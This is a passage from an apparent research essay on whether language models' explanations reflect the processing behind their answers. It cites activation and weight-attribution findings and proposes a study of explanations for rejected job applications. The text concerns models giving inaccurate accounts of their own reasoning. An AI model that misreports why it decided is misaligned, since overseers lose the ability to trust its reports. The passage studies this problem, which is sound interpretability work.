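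They also copied activations between runs to see whether changes that affected the answer affected the explanation too. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. Some correlation is expected because the model starts both tasks by reading the same question, but the difference suggests that the first model's explanations and answers come from more of the same processing.

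### From trained reports to "Why?"

Guo and colleagues name the hint in their question and ask the model what would happen without it. An employer who asks "Why?" names no influence, and may not know that the file contains a note. The model then has to find the influence as well as judge its effect. The successes above with injected concepts, implanted habits and named hints don't establish that a trained model can do this after a direct answer.

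A study could test it as follows:

1. Collect rejected applications that all contain an unfavourable note and too little experience. Use reruns to sort them by which of the two decided the answer.
2. Train one copy of the model to report injected concepts and another to predict the effect of removing hints. Train a third on the same hint examples with the correct explanations shuffled, so that it learns to talk about hints but not when they matter. Keep job applications and the question "Why?" out of all the training.
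3. Repeat the reruns on each copy, because training may have changed what decides its answers.
4. Have each copy answer yes or no directly, then ask "Why?" and allow one sentence.

The score for each copy would be

score = (share citing the note when it decided the answer) − (share citing it when it did not)

Suppose explanations mention the notes 5 percent of the time, whether or not the notes decided the answer. If training raised both shares to 80 percent, the model would have learned only to mention notes. If training raised the share to 80 percent where the notes were decisive but only to 10 percent where they weren't, the explanations would contain real information about the decisions. However, the notes might be harsher in the files where they were decisive, and a model could then tell when to mention them from the text alone. To check for this, a near-identical model should also try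 to explain the same answers from the same text.

A good score would not show whether the explanation drew on the internal state that produced the answer. Editing the model's internal representation of the note, as in the earlier proposal about poor references and rudeness, would test that directly. Atkinson and colleagues offer a less direct check that does not require reading the explanations. They estimated how much each part of a model's added weights contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported their preferences accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups, while choices depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.
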